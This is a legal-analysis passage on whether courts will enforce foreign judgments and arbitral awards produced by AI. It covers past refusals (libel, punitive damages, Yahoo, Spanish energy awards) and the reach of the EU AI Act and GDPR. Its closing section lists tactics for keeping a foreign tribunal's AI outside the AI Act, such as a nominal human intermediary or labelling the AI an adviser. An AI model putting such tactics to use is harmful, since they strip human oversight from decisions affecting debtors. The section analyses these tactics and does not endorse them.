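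The cases about algorithms that López Rodríguez cites are all domestic. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a secret system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they received warnings about its limits. In both disputes, the court and the parties knew about the software. No court seems to have refused a foreign judgment because AI had produced it.

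### Judgments without reasons

Courts already have experience with judgments that do not explain how they were reached. In Trade Agency v. Seramico (2012), Seramico had won a default judgment for about £290,000 in London and sought to enforce it in Latvia. Trade Agency objected that it had never received the claim and that the judgment gave no reasons. English courts issue such judgments without examining the merits if the defendant does not respond.

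The CJEU held that the Latvian court could check the details of delivery in the London certificate against other evidence. The Latvian court could refuse enforcement over the missing reasons only if it found, looking at the proceedings as a whole, a manifest and disproportionate breach of the right to a fair trial because the defendant had no effective way to appeal. The CJEU also held that saving time and money on undisputed claims was a legitimate reason for a short judgment.

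An automated default judgment is in much the same position. A debtor who could have asked a human judge to set it aside but didn't will find it hard to argue that the procedure was unfair. That objection is much stronger if the host state allows no appeal, or only an appeal to the same software.

French courts start from a stricter rule. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held in Polypetrol (1991) that recognising a foreign judgment without reasons violates French international public policy unless the creditor produces documents that can take the place of the reasons. The statement of claim may be enough if it explains the debt and the judgment grants what the creditor asked for. A judgment from a simple program that checks whether rent arrived could easily meet this test, because the result follows from the claim and a few dates.

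Both tests check for missing reasons, which suits older software that filled in templates. A language model can produce ten pages of orderly reasoning for any result. The arbitrator's award in Quebec was also fully reasoned, and its weakness was discovered only because someone looked up the citations. A French judge who received a well-written foreign judgment would have no cause to ask for further documents. López Rodríguez worries that opaque systems deprive the parties of real reasons, but the rules on missing reasons do not cover reasons that look complete and played no part in the decision.

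### When would a court refuse?

A court is unlikely to refuse to enforce a foreign judgment on an undisputed debt just because software produced it, provided the debtor received the claim and could have brought it before a human judge. Many enforcing states use software in the same way. Santaló Goris describes German domestic payment orders as often coming from a computer system without direct human involvement, so a German judge could hardly hold that a Latvian order violates the basic principles of German law because it was produced the same way. Consumer debts are the main exception, because in the EU the court must be able to check the contract for unfair terms.

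Courts are likely to refuse enforcement when software decides a contested case and no human judge is available at any stage. The debtor could rely on the right to a defence, as Krombach did, and on the lack of an effective appeal. EU courts would probably be receptive to these arguments. This remains a prediction, because no member of the Hague Judgments Convention appears to let software decide contested civil claims in this way.

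A judgment that software drafted and a judge signed after little thought falls between these two cases. It may become the most common kind, and the hardest to challenge, since the debtor would need evidence from inside a foreign court. A judge asked to enforce it might suspect this and still agree, because a judge whom their state trusts signed it.

Protection is again weakest for debtors who do not respond. Under the EU's ordinary rules on judgments, a court considers refusing enforcement only if an interested party applies. The Hague Judgments Convention does not specify who must raise the grounds for refusal in Article 7, and it leaves the procedure to the enforcing state. A state could therefore direct its judges to ask, for every foreign default judgment, whether a human was available to hear the debtor, and to require proof from the creditor before anything is seized.

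## Have single states kept out foreign decisions they objected to?

Courts have refused to enforce foreign decisions for many reasons unrelated to software. American courts have rejected foreign libel judgments that gave speech too little protection, and German courts have rejected awards of punitive damages. These disputes are the best evidence of what a refusal achieves. For each one, this section covers what the state objected to, what its courts did, whether the winner collected in another country, and whether anyone abroad then behaved differently.

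### English libel judgments in the United States

English libel law used to favour claimants much more than American law does. Defendants had to prove that their statements were true, and foreigners could sue in London over publications with only a handful of English readers, which critics called libel tourism. In 2003 the New York writer Rachel Ehrenfeld published *Funding Evil*, which accused the Saudi businessman Khalid bin Mahfouz of financing terrorism. English buyers ordered 23 copies online. Bin Mahfouz sued in London, Ehrenfeld did not defend the case, and in 2005 the High Court awarded him and two sons £30,000 plus costs.

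A New York court had already rejected such a judgment in 1992, and Maryland's highest court rejected another, for £240,000, in 1997. Ehrenfeld wanted a similar ruling without waiting for bin Mahfouz to try to collect, but New York's highest court held in 2007 that it had no authority over him. New York then passed a statute for people in Ehrenfeld's position. Letters Blogatory's *Recognition of foreign judgments in defamation cases* (2011) lists Illinois, Florida and California as states with similar laws.

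Congress followed with the *Securing the Protection of our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act* (2010), known as the SPEECH Act, and justified it partly by finding that foreign libel judgments at odds with the First Amendment were increasingly common. The Act, as reproduced in Justia's *Recognition of foreign defamation judgments* (2020), forbids American courts to recognise a foreign libel judgment unless the winner shows either that the foreign law protected speech at least as well as the First Amendment would have, or that an American court applying the First Amendment would have reached the same result. The foreign court must also have had authority over the defendant by American standards.

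The SPEECH Act is stronger than the public policy exception in two ways. Goldman (2010), in *New Anti-Libel Tourism Act (HR 2765) Extends 47 USC 230*, points out that the party seeking enforcement bears the burden of proof, whereas under the New York Convention the losing party must prove most objections. A judge cannot recognise the judgment without making the required findings, so the Act should also protect a writer who never appears in court. The Act binds both state and federal courts, as the Congressional Research Service's *The SPEECH Act* notes, so a creditor gains nothing from Shill's tactic of starting in a lenient state.

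The Act has worked as Congress intended. In 2013 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Nova Scotia judgment of C$427,000 against a Mississippi blogger who had not defended the Canadian case. But the Act protects only a defendant's assets in the United States. In 2007 Cambridge University Press, faced with a claim by bin Mahfouz, had apologised and pulped *Alms for Jihad*, a book by two Americans. The publisher was English, so no American statute could have protected it.

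England changed the law soon afterwards with the Defamation Act 2013, which took effect in January 2014. Claimants must now show serious harm to reputation. A court can hear a case against a defendant who lives abroad only if England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for it, although the Act at first exempted defendants in the EU from this rule. In Wright v Ver (2020) the Court of Appeal relied on the rule to turn away a claim against a bitcoin investor based overseas, even though the claimant lived in England.

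The American statutes probably contributed to this reform. A House of Commons committee wrote in 2010 that it was humiliating that American legislators felt they had to protect free speech from English courts. But British writers and scientists also had their own reasons for wanting reform. In 2008 the British Chiropractic Association sued the science writer Simon Singh over a newspaper article, and the campaign that grew around the case had little to do with foreign claimants. American pressure alone might have achieved much less.

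### Yahoo and the French orders

French law prohibits the display of Nazi objects for sale, but in 2000 users in France could see such items on the auction site of Yahoo, a Californian company. Two French anti-racism groups sued in Paris, and in May the judge ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France. Yahoo replied that this was technically impossible, so the judge appointed three experts. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and could raise that to almost 90% by also asking users their nationality. In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day.

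Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the orders unenforceable, and in November 2001 the court did so on First Amendment grounds. An appeals court threw out that ruling in January 2006. Six of the eleven judges who heard the appeal voted to dismiss the case, three because in their view the California court had no authority over the French groups and three because in their view the dispute was premature. The groups had never tried to collect any money in the United States, so no court there had to rule on an actual attempt to enforce the orders.

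Yahoo had already banned Nazi items from its auctions worldwide in January 2001, before the penalty could begin. It denied that the Paris case was the reason, but the timing makes that hard to believe. Yahoo had a French subsidiary and French advertisers, so it had reasons to care about French law however an American judge ruled.

European courts now have wider powers over online content. Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, gives the example of an unauthorised digital replica of the actress Catherine Deneuve made in the United States. A French judge could hear Deneuve's claim for the worldwide harm, because her main interests are in France, and could order the replica removed everywhere. Treppoz thinks this order would be very strong if France or the EU could enforce it, but perhaps quite weak if it needed recognition in the United States. Unlike Yahoo, an anonymous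 creator of deepfakes in Ohio may have nothing to lose in France.

### Punitive damages

American juries can award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, on top of compensation for the victim. Many legal systems leave punishment to the criminal courts. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a Californian judgment of about $750,000 against a man who had sexually abused a boy and had since moved to Germany. It enforced the compensation and refused the $400,000 that was purely punitive. In 1997 Japan's Supreme Court did the same with another Californian judgment, refusing $1,125,000 in punitive damages.

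Other countries have softened their position. Italy's highest court refused outright to enforce an American judgment in 2007, but decided in 2017 that punitive damages are not inherently contrary to public policy if the foreign law clearly authorises and limits them. France's highest court said much the same in 2010, but refused to enforce the judgment before it because the $1.46 million in punitive damages was out of proportion to the loss.

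None of this appears to have changed American practice. The US Supreme Court restricted punitive damages in 2003, suggesting that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but it relied on the US Constitution, not foreign objections. The refusing states did get their position into treaties, as both Hague conventions let a court refuse the part of a judgment that does not compensate for actual loss.

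A refusal can also provoke the court that gave the judgment to impose new restrictions. SAS Institute, an American software company, won $26.4 million from World Programming, a British competitor, and a court in North Carolina tripled the sum to $79.1 million. British legislation of 1980 bars enforcement of multiplied damages. In 2018 the High Court in London refused to enforce the judgment, partly on that ground, which protected World Programming's property in England. The American court then barred the company from licensing its software to new customers in the United States until it paid, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2020.

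### Real Madrid v. Le Monde

Refusals of this kind also happen inside the European Union, where courts are supposed to trust each other's judgments. In December 2006 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the football clubs Real Madrid and Barcelona had used the services of a doctor at the centre of a cycling doping scandal. A Madrid court found the report defamatory. By 2014 Le Monde and its journalist owed about €390,000 to Real Madrid and €33,000 to a member of the club's medical team, including interest and costs.

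The club tried to collect in Paris. The Court of Appeal there refused in 2020 because such sums would discourage journalists from reporting on similar subjects, and France's highest court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the EU. In October 2024 that court held that judges must refuse enforcement to the extent that it would manifestly breach press freedom. They may not reconsider whether the article was defamatory, but they may assess whether the damages are manifestly disproportionate, taking into account the defendants' resources, how serious their fault was and how much harm they did. If only part of the sum is excessive, they refuse only that part.

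Before this ruling, a Belgian or Italian judge could have treated the Paris decision as specific to French law. Now every court in the EU has to apply the same test, because press freedom is part of the EU's charter of rights. There is no sign yet that Spanish courts have reduced their libel awards in response. Since Le Monde's assets are mainly in France, the club had little reason to seek enforcement anywhere else.

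### Competition law and football bans

The Court of Justice had done something similar for arbitral awards in Eco Swiss v. Benetton (1999). Benetton had ended a watch licence early, and arbitrators in the Netherlands ordered it to pay $23.75 million to Eco Swiss and $2.8 million to the watchmaker Bulova. Benetton argued only afterwards that the licence broke EU competition law by dividing up markets. The Court of Justice held that a national court must annul an award that breaches this law if it would annul one that breaches national public policy. It also accepted that national time limits for challenging awards apply, so Benetton could still lose.

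Dutch judges later applied the rule to foreign awards. In 2005 the Hague Court of Appeal refused to enforce three American awards because the licence behind them conflicted with EU competition law. Switzerland is outside the EU, and its Federal Supreme Court held in 2006 that competition law, whether European or Swiss, is not part of the public policy that an international award must comply with.

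Arbitrators nevertheless have good reason to consider EU competition law even when they sit in Geneva, because the winner may need to collect in Milan or Munich. The International Chamber of Commerce, whose court administers many large cases, requires its tribunals to make every effort to produce an enforceable award. In arbitration, the prospect of refusal can therefore influence the decision itself, though it is hard to measure how many awards have come out differently as a result.

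Refusing to enforce a foreign decision has less effect when the winner does not need a court. FIFA, world football's governing body, punished the Belgian club RFC Seraing for selling shares in its players' transfer value to an investment company. It fined the club 150,000 Swiss francs and barred it from registering new players for several transfer windows. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, whose jurisdiction clubs must accept to compete, largely upheld the punishment in 2017, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court rejected a challenge in 2018. FIFA did not need a Belgian judge to enforce the punishment, because it controls player registration.

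When Seraing sued in Belgium, the courts treated the award as final. The Court of Justice disagreed in August 2025. It held that because clubs have no real choice about accepting CAS arbitration, a court in the EU must be able to review such an award for compliance with EU public policy, even if the federation never asks for enforcement. That court must also be able to grant interim relief. This is the closest precedent for an automated platform that decides a dispute and carries out the result itself, though the ruling depended on arbitration that one side had imposed and on rules that affect business across the EU.

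Sports bodies have begun to adapt, partly because of a December 2023 ruling against the International Skating Union. UEFA, which runs European football, now lets some CAS arbitrations have their seat in Dublin, where an EU court can supervise them.

### Awards annulled at the seat

If the objecting state is the seat of the arbitration, its courts can annul the award, but courts elsewhere may still enforce it. In 1995 a Cairo court annulled an award of about $17 million that Chromalloy, an American company, had won against Egypt over a helicopter maintenance contract. Courts in Washington and Paris enforced the award despite the annulment. Kraszewski describes France as the only country that gives no deference to foreign judgments on arbitral awards.

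American courts have since become more cautious and usually respect an annulment unless it offends basic American notions of justice. They found that a Mexican annulment did so in a dispute between the state oil company Pemex and Commisa, a subsidiary of the American engineering group KBR. Arbitrators awarded Commisa roughly $300 million in 2009, but a Mexican court annulled the award in 2011, relying partly on a statute that Mexico had passed after the parties signed the contract. A federal court in New York enforced the award in 2013, an appeals court agreed in 2016, and Pemex settled for about $435 million in 2017.

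### Spain's unpaid energy awards

The largest current dispute concerns investors who built solar and wind plants in Spain after a 2007 decree promised generous prices for their electricity. Spain later repealed the scheme, and investors claimed compensation under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets them take a state to arbitration. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys lists awards such as €290.6 million to the American-owned group NextEra and €41.76 million to 9REN, both from May 2019.

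The European Union objects to the arbitration itself. The Court of Justice held in Achmea (2018) and Komstroy (2021) that an investor from one member state cannot take another member state to a private tribunal, because that removes questions of EU law from EU courts. In March 2025 the European Commission added that paying the award to one infrastructure investor, Antin, would be illegal state aid. Spain therefore argues that EU law forbids it to pay.

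Most of these awards come from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. The ICSID Convention of 1965 has no public policy exception. Each member state must treat an award's financial obligations like a final judgment of its own courts, and only an ICSID committee can annul the award. Courts outside the EU have relied on this to reject Spain's argument:

- In Australia the Federal Court ruled on four awards totalling €470 million on 29 August 2025, according to Daily Jus (2026). The creditors' brief in *Kingdom of Spain v. Blasket Renewable Investments LLC* (2025) describes the judge as finding that Spain wanted Australia to disregard its own treaty obligations.
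- In Britain the Supreme Court held unanimously on 4 March 2026 that Spain cannot use state immunity to stop a creditor registering an award. The sum was €112 million, later reduced by €11 million, according to the press summary of *Kingdom of Spain v Infrastructure Services Luxembourg S.À.R.L* (2026).
- In Singapore the High Court dismissed Spain's immunity claim in *NextEra Energy Global Holdings BV and another v Kingdom of Spain* (2026). Spain lost its appeal in October, leaving it liable for €291 million, as El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026) reported.
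- In the United States an appeals court ruled in August 2024 that American courts can hear these cases. The Supreme Court refused to review that ruling on 29 June 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Spain's Petition For Review Of Intra-EU Arbitration Cases* (2026).

American trial courts have since enforced the awards almost routinely. Four judgments worth €98.1 million in October 2026 brought the American total to 13, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026). Spain is still contesting enforcement and will rely on points raised by the Trump administration, according to Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*.

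Whether a national court can annul an award depends on the type of award. In 2022 a Swedish court declared an award to the Foresight investors against Spain invalid under EU law, as Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) describes. The court could do this because the arbitration had its seat in Sweden and did not fall under ICSID. Creditors must enforce this kind of award through the New York Convention, and foreign courts may refuse to enforce it once it has been annulled. WilmerHale's *Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards in the Post-NextEra Era* (2026) reports that a Washington court refused to enforce the energy trader Mercuria's award against Poland because a Swedish court had set it aside on the same ground. WilmerHale expects investors to prefer ICSID because no national court can annul its awards.

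#### Collecting the money

The winners of these cases have collected much less money than the totals suggest. The ICSID Convention leaves seizure to each country's domestic law, including its rules on immunity, according to the law firm HFW. States generally keep immunity for property they use for public purposes. Economía Digital's *Guerra judicial por las renovables* (2026) reports that Spain's national football team avoided seizure in June 2026 because a US court found that the football federation controls its own budget.

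The creditors have had some success in Brussels, where Eurocontrol has its headquarters. Eurocontrol collects air traffic charges from airlines and passes Spain's share to Enaire, the Spanish state air traffic company. Air Freight News' *Belgian court backs seizure of Spanish assets in renewables saga* reports that a Brussels court let Blasket, an American fund that buys awards, claim €32 million of that money. The Brussels Court of Appeal's decision gave part of the sum in yen, so the original investor was probably Japanese and the EU's objection to disputes between its own members may not have applied. In another case, Belgian courts attached €482.4 million for the fund OperaFund, according to The Corner's *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire*.

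By contrast, in October 2026 a Belgian court annulled an attachment that Blasket had obtained against Spain and ruled that enforcing the awards was illegal, according to Europa Press' *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España* (2026). Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026) reports that Spain recovered €75.7 million.

The EU's position may be less firm than that ruling suggests. According to *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026), an opinion that Advocate General Athanasios Rantos gave at the Court of Justice in November 2026 undermines Spain's main argument for not paying. The article appeared in a newspaper hostile to the Spanish government, and the court does not have to follow the opinion.

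In late 2026 Spain therefore still owed most of the money. Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026) reported that the companies counted 27 unpaid awards worth about €1.75 billion. El Español's *EEUU embarga a España* (2026) gave a total of €2.3 billion in September. Interest and costs may explain the difference. Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU* (2026) estimated that about €935 million was enforceable.

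### What the refusals achieved

| Decision objected to | What the objecting state's courts did | Enforced elsewhere? | Did practice abroad change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English libel judgments (US objection) | Refused from 1992, and by statute from 2010 | English assets stayed exposed | Yes, England reformed its law in 2013, mainly under domestic pressure |
| French orders against Yahoo, 2000 (US objection) | Declared unenforceable in 2001; dismissed on appeal in 2006 | Nobody tried | No change in France; Yahoo banned the items anyway |
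| US punitive damages (German and other objections) | Enforced only the compensation, Germany since 1992 | Yes, in the US | No, though the Hague conventions now allow partial refusal |
| Spanish libel damages against Le Monde (French objection) | Refused in 2020; EU-wide test in 2024 | No known attempt | No sign of it yet |
| Awards that break EU competition law | Refused or annulled, since Eco Swiss in 1999 | Switzerland lets such awards stand | Probably, because arbitrators want enforceable awards |
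| CAS award against RFC Seraing | Review by EU courts required since 2025 | FIFA applied the ban itself | Partly, with some cases able to move to Dublin |
| Awards annulled in Egypt and Mexico | Annulled in 1995 and 2011 | Yes, in the US and France | Pemex settled for about $435 million |
| Energy awards against Spain (EU objection) | Mostly refused inside the EU | Yes, in four countries outside it | Investors have reason to prefer ICSID |

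Refusal has most consistently protected assets in the refusing state. Ehrenfeld's savings in New York were safe, as were World Programming's premises in England. A refusal rarely binds other courts, because each judge applies their own country's law and treaty obligations. The Australian judge had to decide only what Australia had promised under the ICSID Convention, not whether Spain was right about EU law.

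Changes abroad are less common, and in these cases they depended on one or more of the following conditions:

- The person or company behind the decision needed something in the refusing state. Arbitrators consider EU competition law because the winner may have to collect there.
- Many courts refused on the same ground. The Court of Justice can impose a rule on 27 countries at once, which a court in Paris cannot do alone.
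- People in the state that issued the decisions already wanted reform, as British writers did.
- The refusing state could annul the award as well as refuse to enforce it, and other courts respected the annulment. This worked in Mercuria's case but not in Pemex's.

### The cases that fit least well

The Yahoo case is the hardest to reconcile with this pattern. An American court refused to enforce the French orders, but Yahoo did what the French judge wanted because it had business in France. An order can therefore succeed abroad without any court there enforcing it. The same would apply to a machine-made decision by a large marketplace. A seller who depends on the marketplace for income will probably accept the decision even when the seller's own courts would refuse to enforce it, so those courts give the seller very little protection.

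The Belgian cases are also a problem, because creditors should never have been able to freeze payments to Enaire if the EU's objection bound every court in the EU. The inconsistency arises partly because some of the awards belonged to investors from outside the EU. It also arises because a creditor can often obtain a freezing order without the debtor present, and the debtor may need months or years to have it lifted. Even a region-wide rule can leave assets exposed during that time. If a court froze a café's bank account for six months, the café might pay a €2,000 debt that the company claiming it could never have enforced.

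Italy is an exception because the refusing state changed its position. Between 2007 and 2017 its courts went from rejecting punitive damages in principle to accepting them with conditions, while American juries kept awarding them as before. By then Italian law had some penalties of its own that went beyond compensation, so judges found it harder to call the idea foreign to their legal order. A state that bans foreign machine-made decisions while its own courts automate debt collection could face the same difficulty.

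Even widely shared refusals to enforce punitive damages put little pressure on American lawyers, because most American judgments involve American defendants with American assets. Refusals to enforce its awards would matter more to the leasing company, whose whole business model relies on collecting in other countries. If one of the dozen countries where its cafés trade refused its awards, the company would lose that share of its income and could drop that country or sue there instead. If most of them did, it would have a strong reason to put a human arbitrator in charge of every case. If its customers were chains with money in several countries, it would take more refusals to produce that change.

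## Can a state's own AI rules reach a system placed abroad?

A court can refuse only the decisions that someone asks it to enforce. A state can also regulate the software and punish whoever runs it, even if the operator and the servers are in another country. The European Union claims this power in the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, but its regulators have struggled to collect fines from companies that own nothing in Europe.

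### Output used in the Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, who develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. *Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the Act to both even if they are outside the EU, provided that "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, explains why the rule exists. Without the rule, an EU company could hire a contractor abroad to run a high-risk system and send back only the results, and the Act would not cover the contractor. The drafters wanted to prevent this kind of jurisdictional arbitrage, which they called circumvention.

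The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article requires only that someone uses it there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) calls the difference slight but material. Suppose an arbitrator in Singapore uses AI to decide a dispute between a Kenyan and a Brazilian company, and the winner later finds that the loser has a bank account in Rotterdam. The arbitrator never intended any use in Europe, so the recital's wording would not cover the case. Under the article's wording, an application to enforce the award in the Netherlands (exequatur) might bring the arbitrator within the Act after the fact. No court seems to have decided whether enforcing an award counts as using the AI's output. The leasing company, by contrast, knows that many of its cafés are in the EU, so it could not plead ignorance.

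The rule may also cover more than legislators intended. Svantesson's *AI and Private International Law* gives the example of sounds that an AI system generates outside Europe and that end up in music software in Europe. Nobody needs protection from that, yet the Act applies. Regulators will have to choose which cases to pursue and ignore most of the conduct that the rule covers.

### When is dispute software high-risk?

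Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which Annex III lists by use, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Point 8(a), quoted in Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026), adds systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. It also covers systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which means settling disputes outside the courts. *Recital 61* limits this second group to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, as an arbitral award does.

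A system is not high-risk if it does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, for example, classifies software that drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders from case data and templates as high-risk, but not software that transcribes hearings, assigns cases to judges or improves the style of a finished judgment. The Act's definition of an AI system excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so e-Court's fixed-rule program would probably have been exempt, while a language model doing the same job would not.

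The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems on certain conditions. The provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer has to assign someone competent to do so. Recital 61 adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", but a recital creates no duty on its own. The Act therefore has no outright ban on software deciding disputes, though a system that ran with no human at all could hardly meet the oversight duty. Point 8(a) covers systems that assist a decision-maker, so an operator could argue that it doesn't cover software that replaces the arbitrator. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would put the riskiest systems outside the rules.

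It is less clear who has to comply. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that treat arbitral institutions as dispute resolution bodies. Sixteen institutions, including the International Chamber of Commerce's court and the American Arbitration Association, replied in July that this puts the duties on the wrong party, because institutions administer cases and tribunals decide them. Aceris Law considers it unclear whether the AAA's AI Arbitrator is high-risk, since a human finalises the award. The Commission's examples suggest it is, if the Act applies to it at all, because they cover systems that prepare decisions for a judge to finish.

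### Which duties apply now?

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by sixteen months, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that has since been updated, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

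| Date | What begins to apply | Relevance to foreign decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring | None of the bans concerns courts or arbitration |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency and a right to an explanation | Limited, for the reasons below |
| 2 December 2026 | Duty to mark AI-generated content, for generators already on the market | May help a judge spot an AI-written award |
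| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | Covers courts, arbitration, hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities | Probably includes software that courts already use |

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to have the deployer explain the system's role in that decision. The postponement doesn't cover this article, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet.

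Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency rules went ahead on time. Providers of systems that generate text must put a machine-readable mark in the output, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A judge with an electronic copy of an award could in principle look for the mark, but would first need a reason to look, and retyping the text may remove it.

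If a provider lawfully put a system on the EU market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only after a significant change to its design. The operator of a system that runs abroad and only sends results into the EU may not be able to claim this exemption, because the system has never been on that market.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR already restricts automated decisions, including those made by companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by law or is based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent,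 the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice counted SCHUFA's credit scores as automated decisions, partly because Article 22 would otherwise be easy to get around. If only the lender's refusal counted, the agency that produced the score would have no duties under the article, and the lender often couldn't explain the score. The court also described the article as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if the person never objects. That could matter a good deal for debtors who never answer a claim.

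The court went further in February 2025 in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must see it and decide what to disclose.

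In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the AI amendments of July 2026 and does not appear to have become law. The United Kingdom has relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions if certain safeguards are in place.

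Article 22 protects only human beings, so it covers a café owner in Lyon who trades under their own name but not the company that runs the café next door. The EU's rules on unfair consumer terms do not give the sole trader this protection. The leasing company would answer that its lease made the automated decision necessary, or that the owner consented. Necessity is hard to argue while human arbitrators are available, and consent takes more than a clause in a standard lease.

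### Can a court refuse an award because it breached the AI Act?

Neither law specifies what happens to a foreign award made in breach of it. *AI in Arbitration* (Pabakhsh, 2025) works through an example in which a Belgian and a German technology company agree to arbitrate in the United States. The arbitration centre uses a drafting tool that does not meet the Act's high-risk requirements and cannot explain its main conclusions. The tribunal does not disclose how far it relied on the tool, and the award lacks proper reasons for several findings. The winner then asks a Belgian court to enforce the award.

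The losing party could first object that the tribunal departed from the agreed procedure, because the parties expected humans to decide, and that the award lacks the reasons Belgian law requires. Pabakhsh supports both objections with the Act's articles on transparency and human oversight.

These arguments are weaker than they look. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the law of the seat governs the procedure, and here that is American law, which does not include the AI Act. A breach of the Act would count only if the parties had agreed to comply with it, perhaps through the centre's own rules. The New York Convention does not list missing reasons as a ground for refusing enforcement, and Belgium cannot add one. The complaint that the tribunal secretly let software do its work is still available, and it succeeded in Quebec without any AI statute.

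The other route is public policy. Pabakhsh argues that secret reliance on an opaque tool could violate the right to a fair hearing under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For comparison, France's highest civil court annulled an award in Dutco (1992) because two defendants had to share one choice of arbitrator while the claimant had its own. The unfairness there was plain from how the tribunal was formed. A drafting tool may disadvantage neither side, so the Belgian judge would probably want to know how it harmed the loser. If the tool produced a finding that the loser never had a chance to answer, the objection would depend on that, and the breach of the Act would be supporting evidence.

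The centre in the example also could not yet breach the high-risk duties. When Pabakhsh wrote, they were due to start in August 2026, but they now start in December 2027.

### Are the AI rules overriding mandatory rules?

If compliance with the AI Act were itself a matter of public policy, the loser would not need to prove any particular unfairness. The argument for this begins with overriding mandatory rules, which EU law defines as rules that a country regards as crucial to its public interests. The AI Act applies regardless of the parties' choice of law and expressly covers operators abroad.

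In Ingmar v Eaton Leonard (2000), a Californian company had a sales agent in the United Kingdom under a contract governed by Californian law, which gave the agent no compensation when the contract ended. The Court of Justice held that the agent could still claim the compensation guaranteed by EU law, because a company could otherwise avoid the rule just by choosing another law. Placing a decision system abroad to avoid human oversight is much the same. The AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, and if regulators cannot collect fines from foreign operators, refusing to enforce their systems' decisions may be the only sanction that affects them. Eco Swiss shows that a rule of EU law can count as public policy, which is a ground for refusing enforcement.

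There are good arguments on the other side. In Eco Swiss, the court stressed that the EU's founding treaty makes anti-competitive agreements automatically void. The AI Act does not void any decision, and its sanctions are fines and the removal of systems from the market. EU lawmakers can also write a specific rule when they want to control the effect of foreign decisions. Article 48 of the GDPR, for example, limits when a foreign judgment ordering a company to hand over personal data can have effect in the EU.

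Many of the duties are also administrative, such as registering the system and keeping logs. A court that refused an award because a software provider had not registered would punish the winner, who may have had no control over the software. The EU has also postponed the duties, exempted unchanged older systems and given public authorities until 2030 to comply. A winner could reasonably argue that a rule is not one of the most basic principles of the EU's legal order if the EU's own courts can do without it until then.

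The case against refusing awards under the Act as a whole seems stronger than the case for it. Human oversight is the most likely exception, because Recital 61 links it directly to how disputes should end. From December 2027 a court could cite the Act as evidence that EU law regards human judgment as fundamental, and refuse an award that no human had considered. Article 22 of the GDPR offers better support today, since it already applies and concerns decisions rather than products. But people can consent to automated decisions under Article 22, which makes it harder to call the rule a principle that no contract can override. No court seems to have refused an award under either law in a reported ruling, and the first to face the question would probably refer it to the Court of Justice.

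### How to stay outside the Act

In their classification, Yew and colleagues included only methods that obey the wording of the Act, defeat its purpose and save money. The Act is so new that most of their evidence comes from other fields, so these are predictions. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a strong motive. Three of the methods would suit a foreign tribunal:

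- **Putting a person between the software and Europe.** The AI runs abroad and gives its output to someone there, who makes the decision that reaches the EU. The company can then argue that Europeans receive a human decision and that nobody uses the AI's output in the Union.
- **Putting ordinary software there instead.** An AI system might rate the evidence, for instance, and a fixed formula might turn the ratings into an award.
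- **Presenting the AI as an adviser.** If a human has to act on every suggestion, the company can argue that the system lacks the autonomy that the Act's definition requires.

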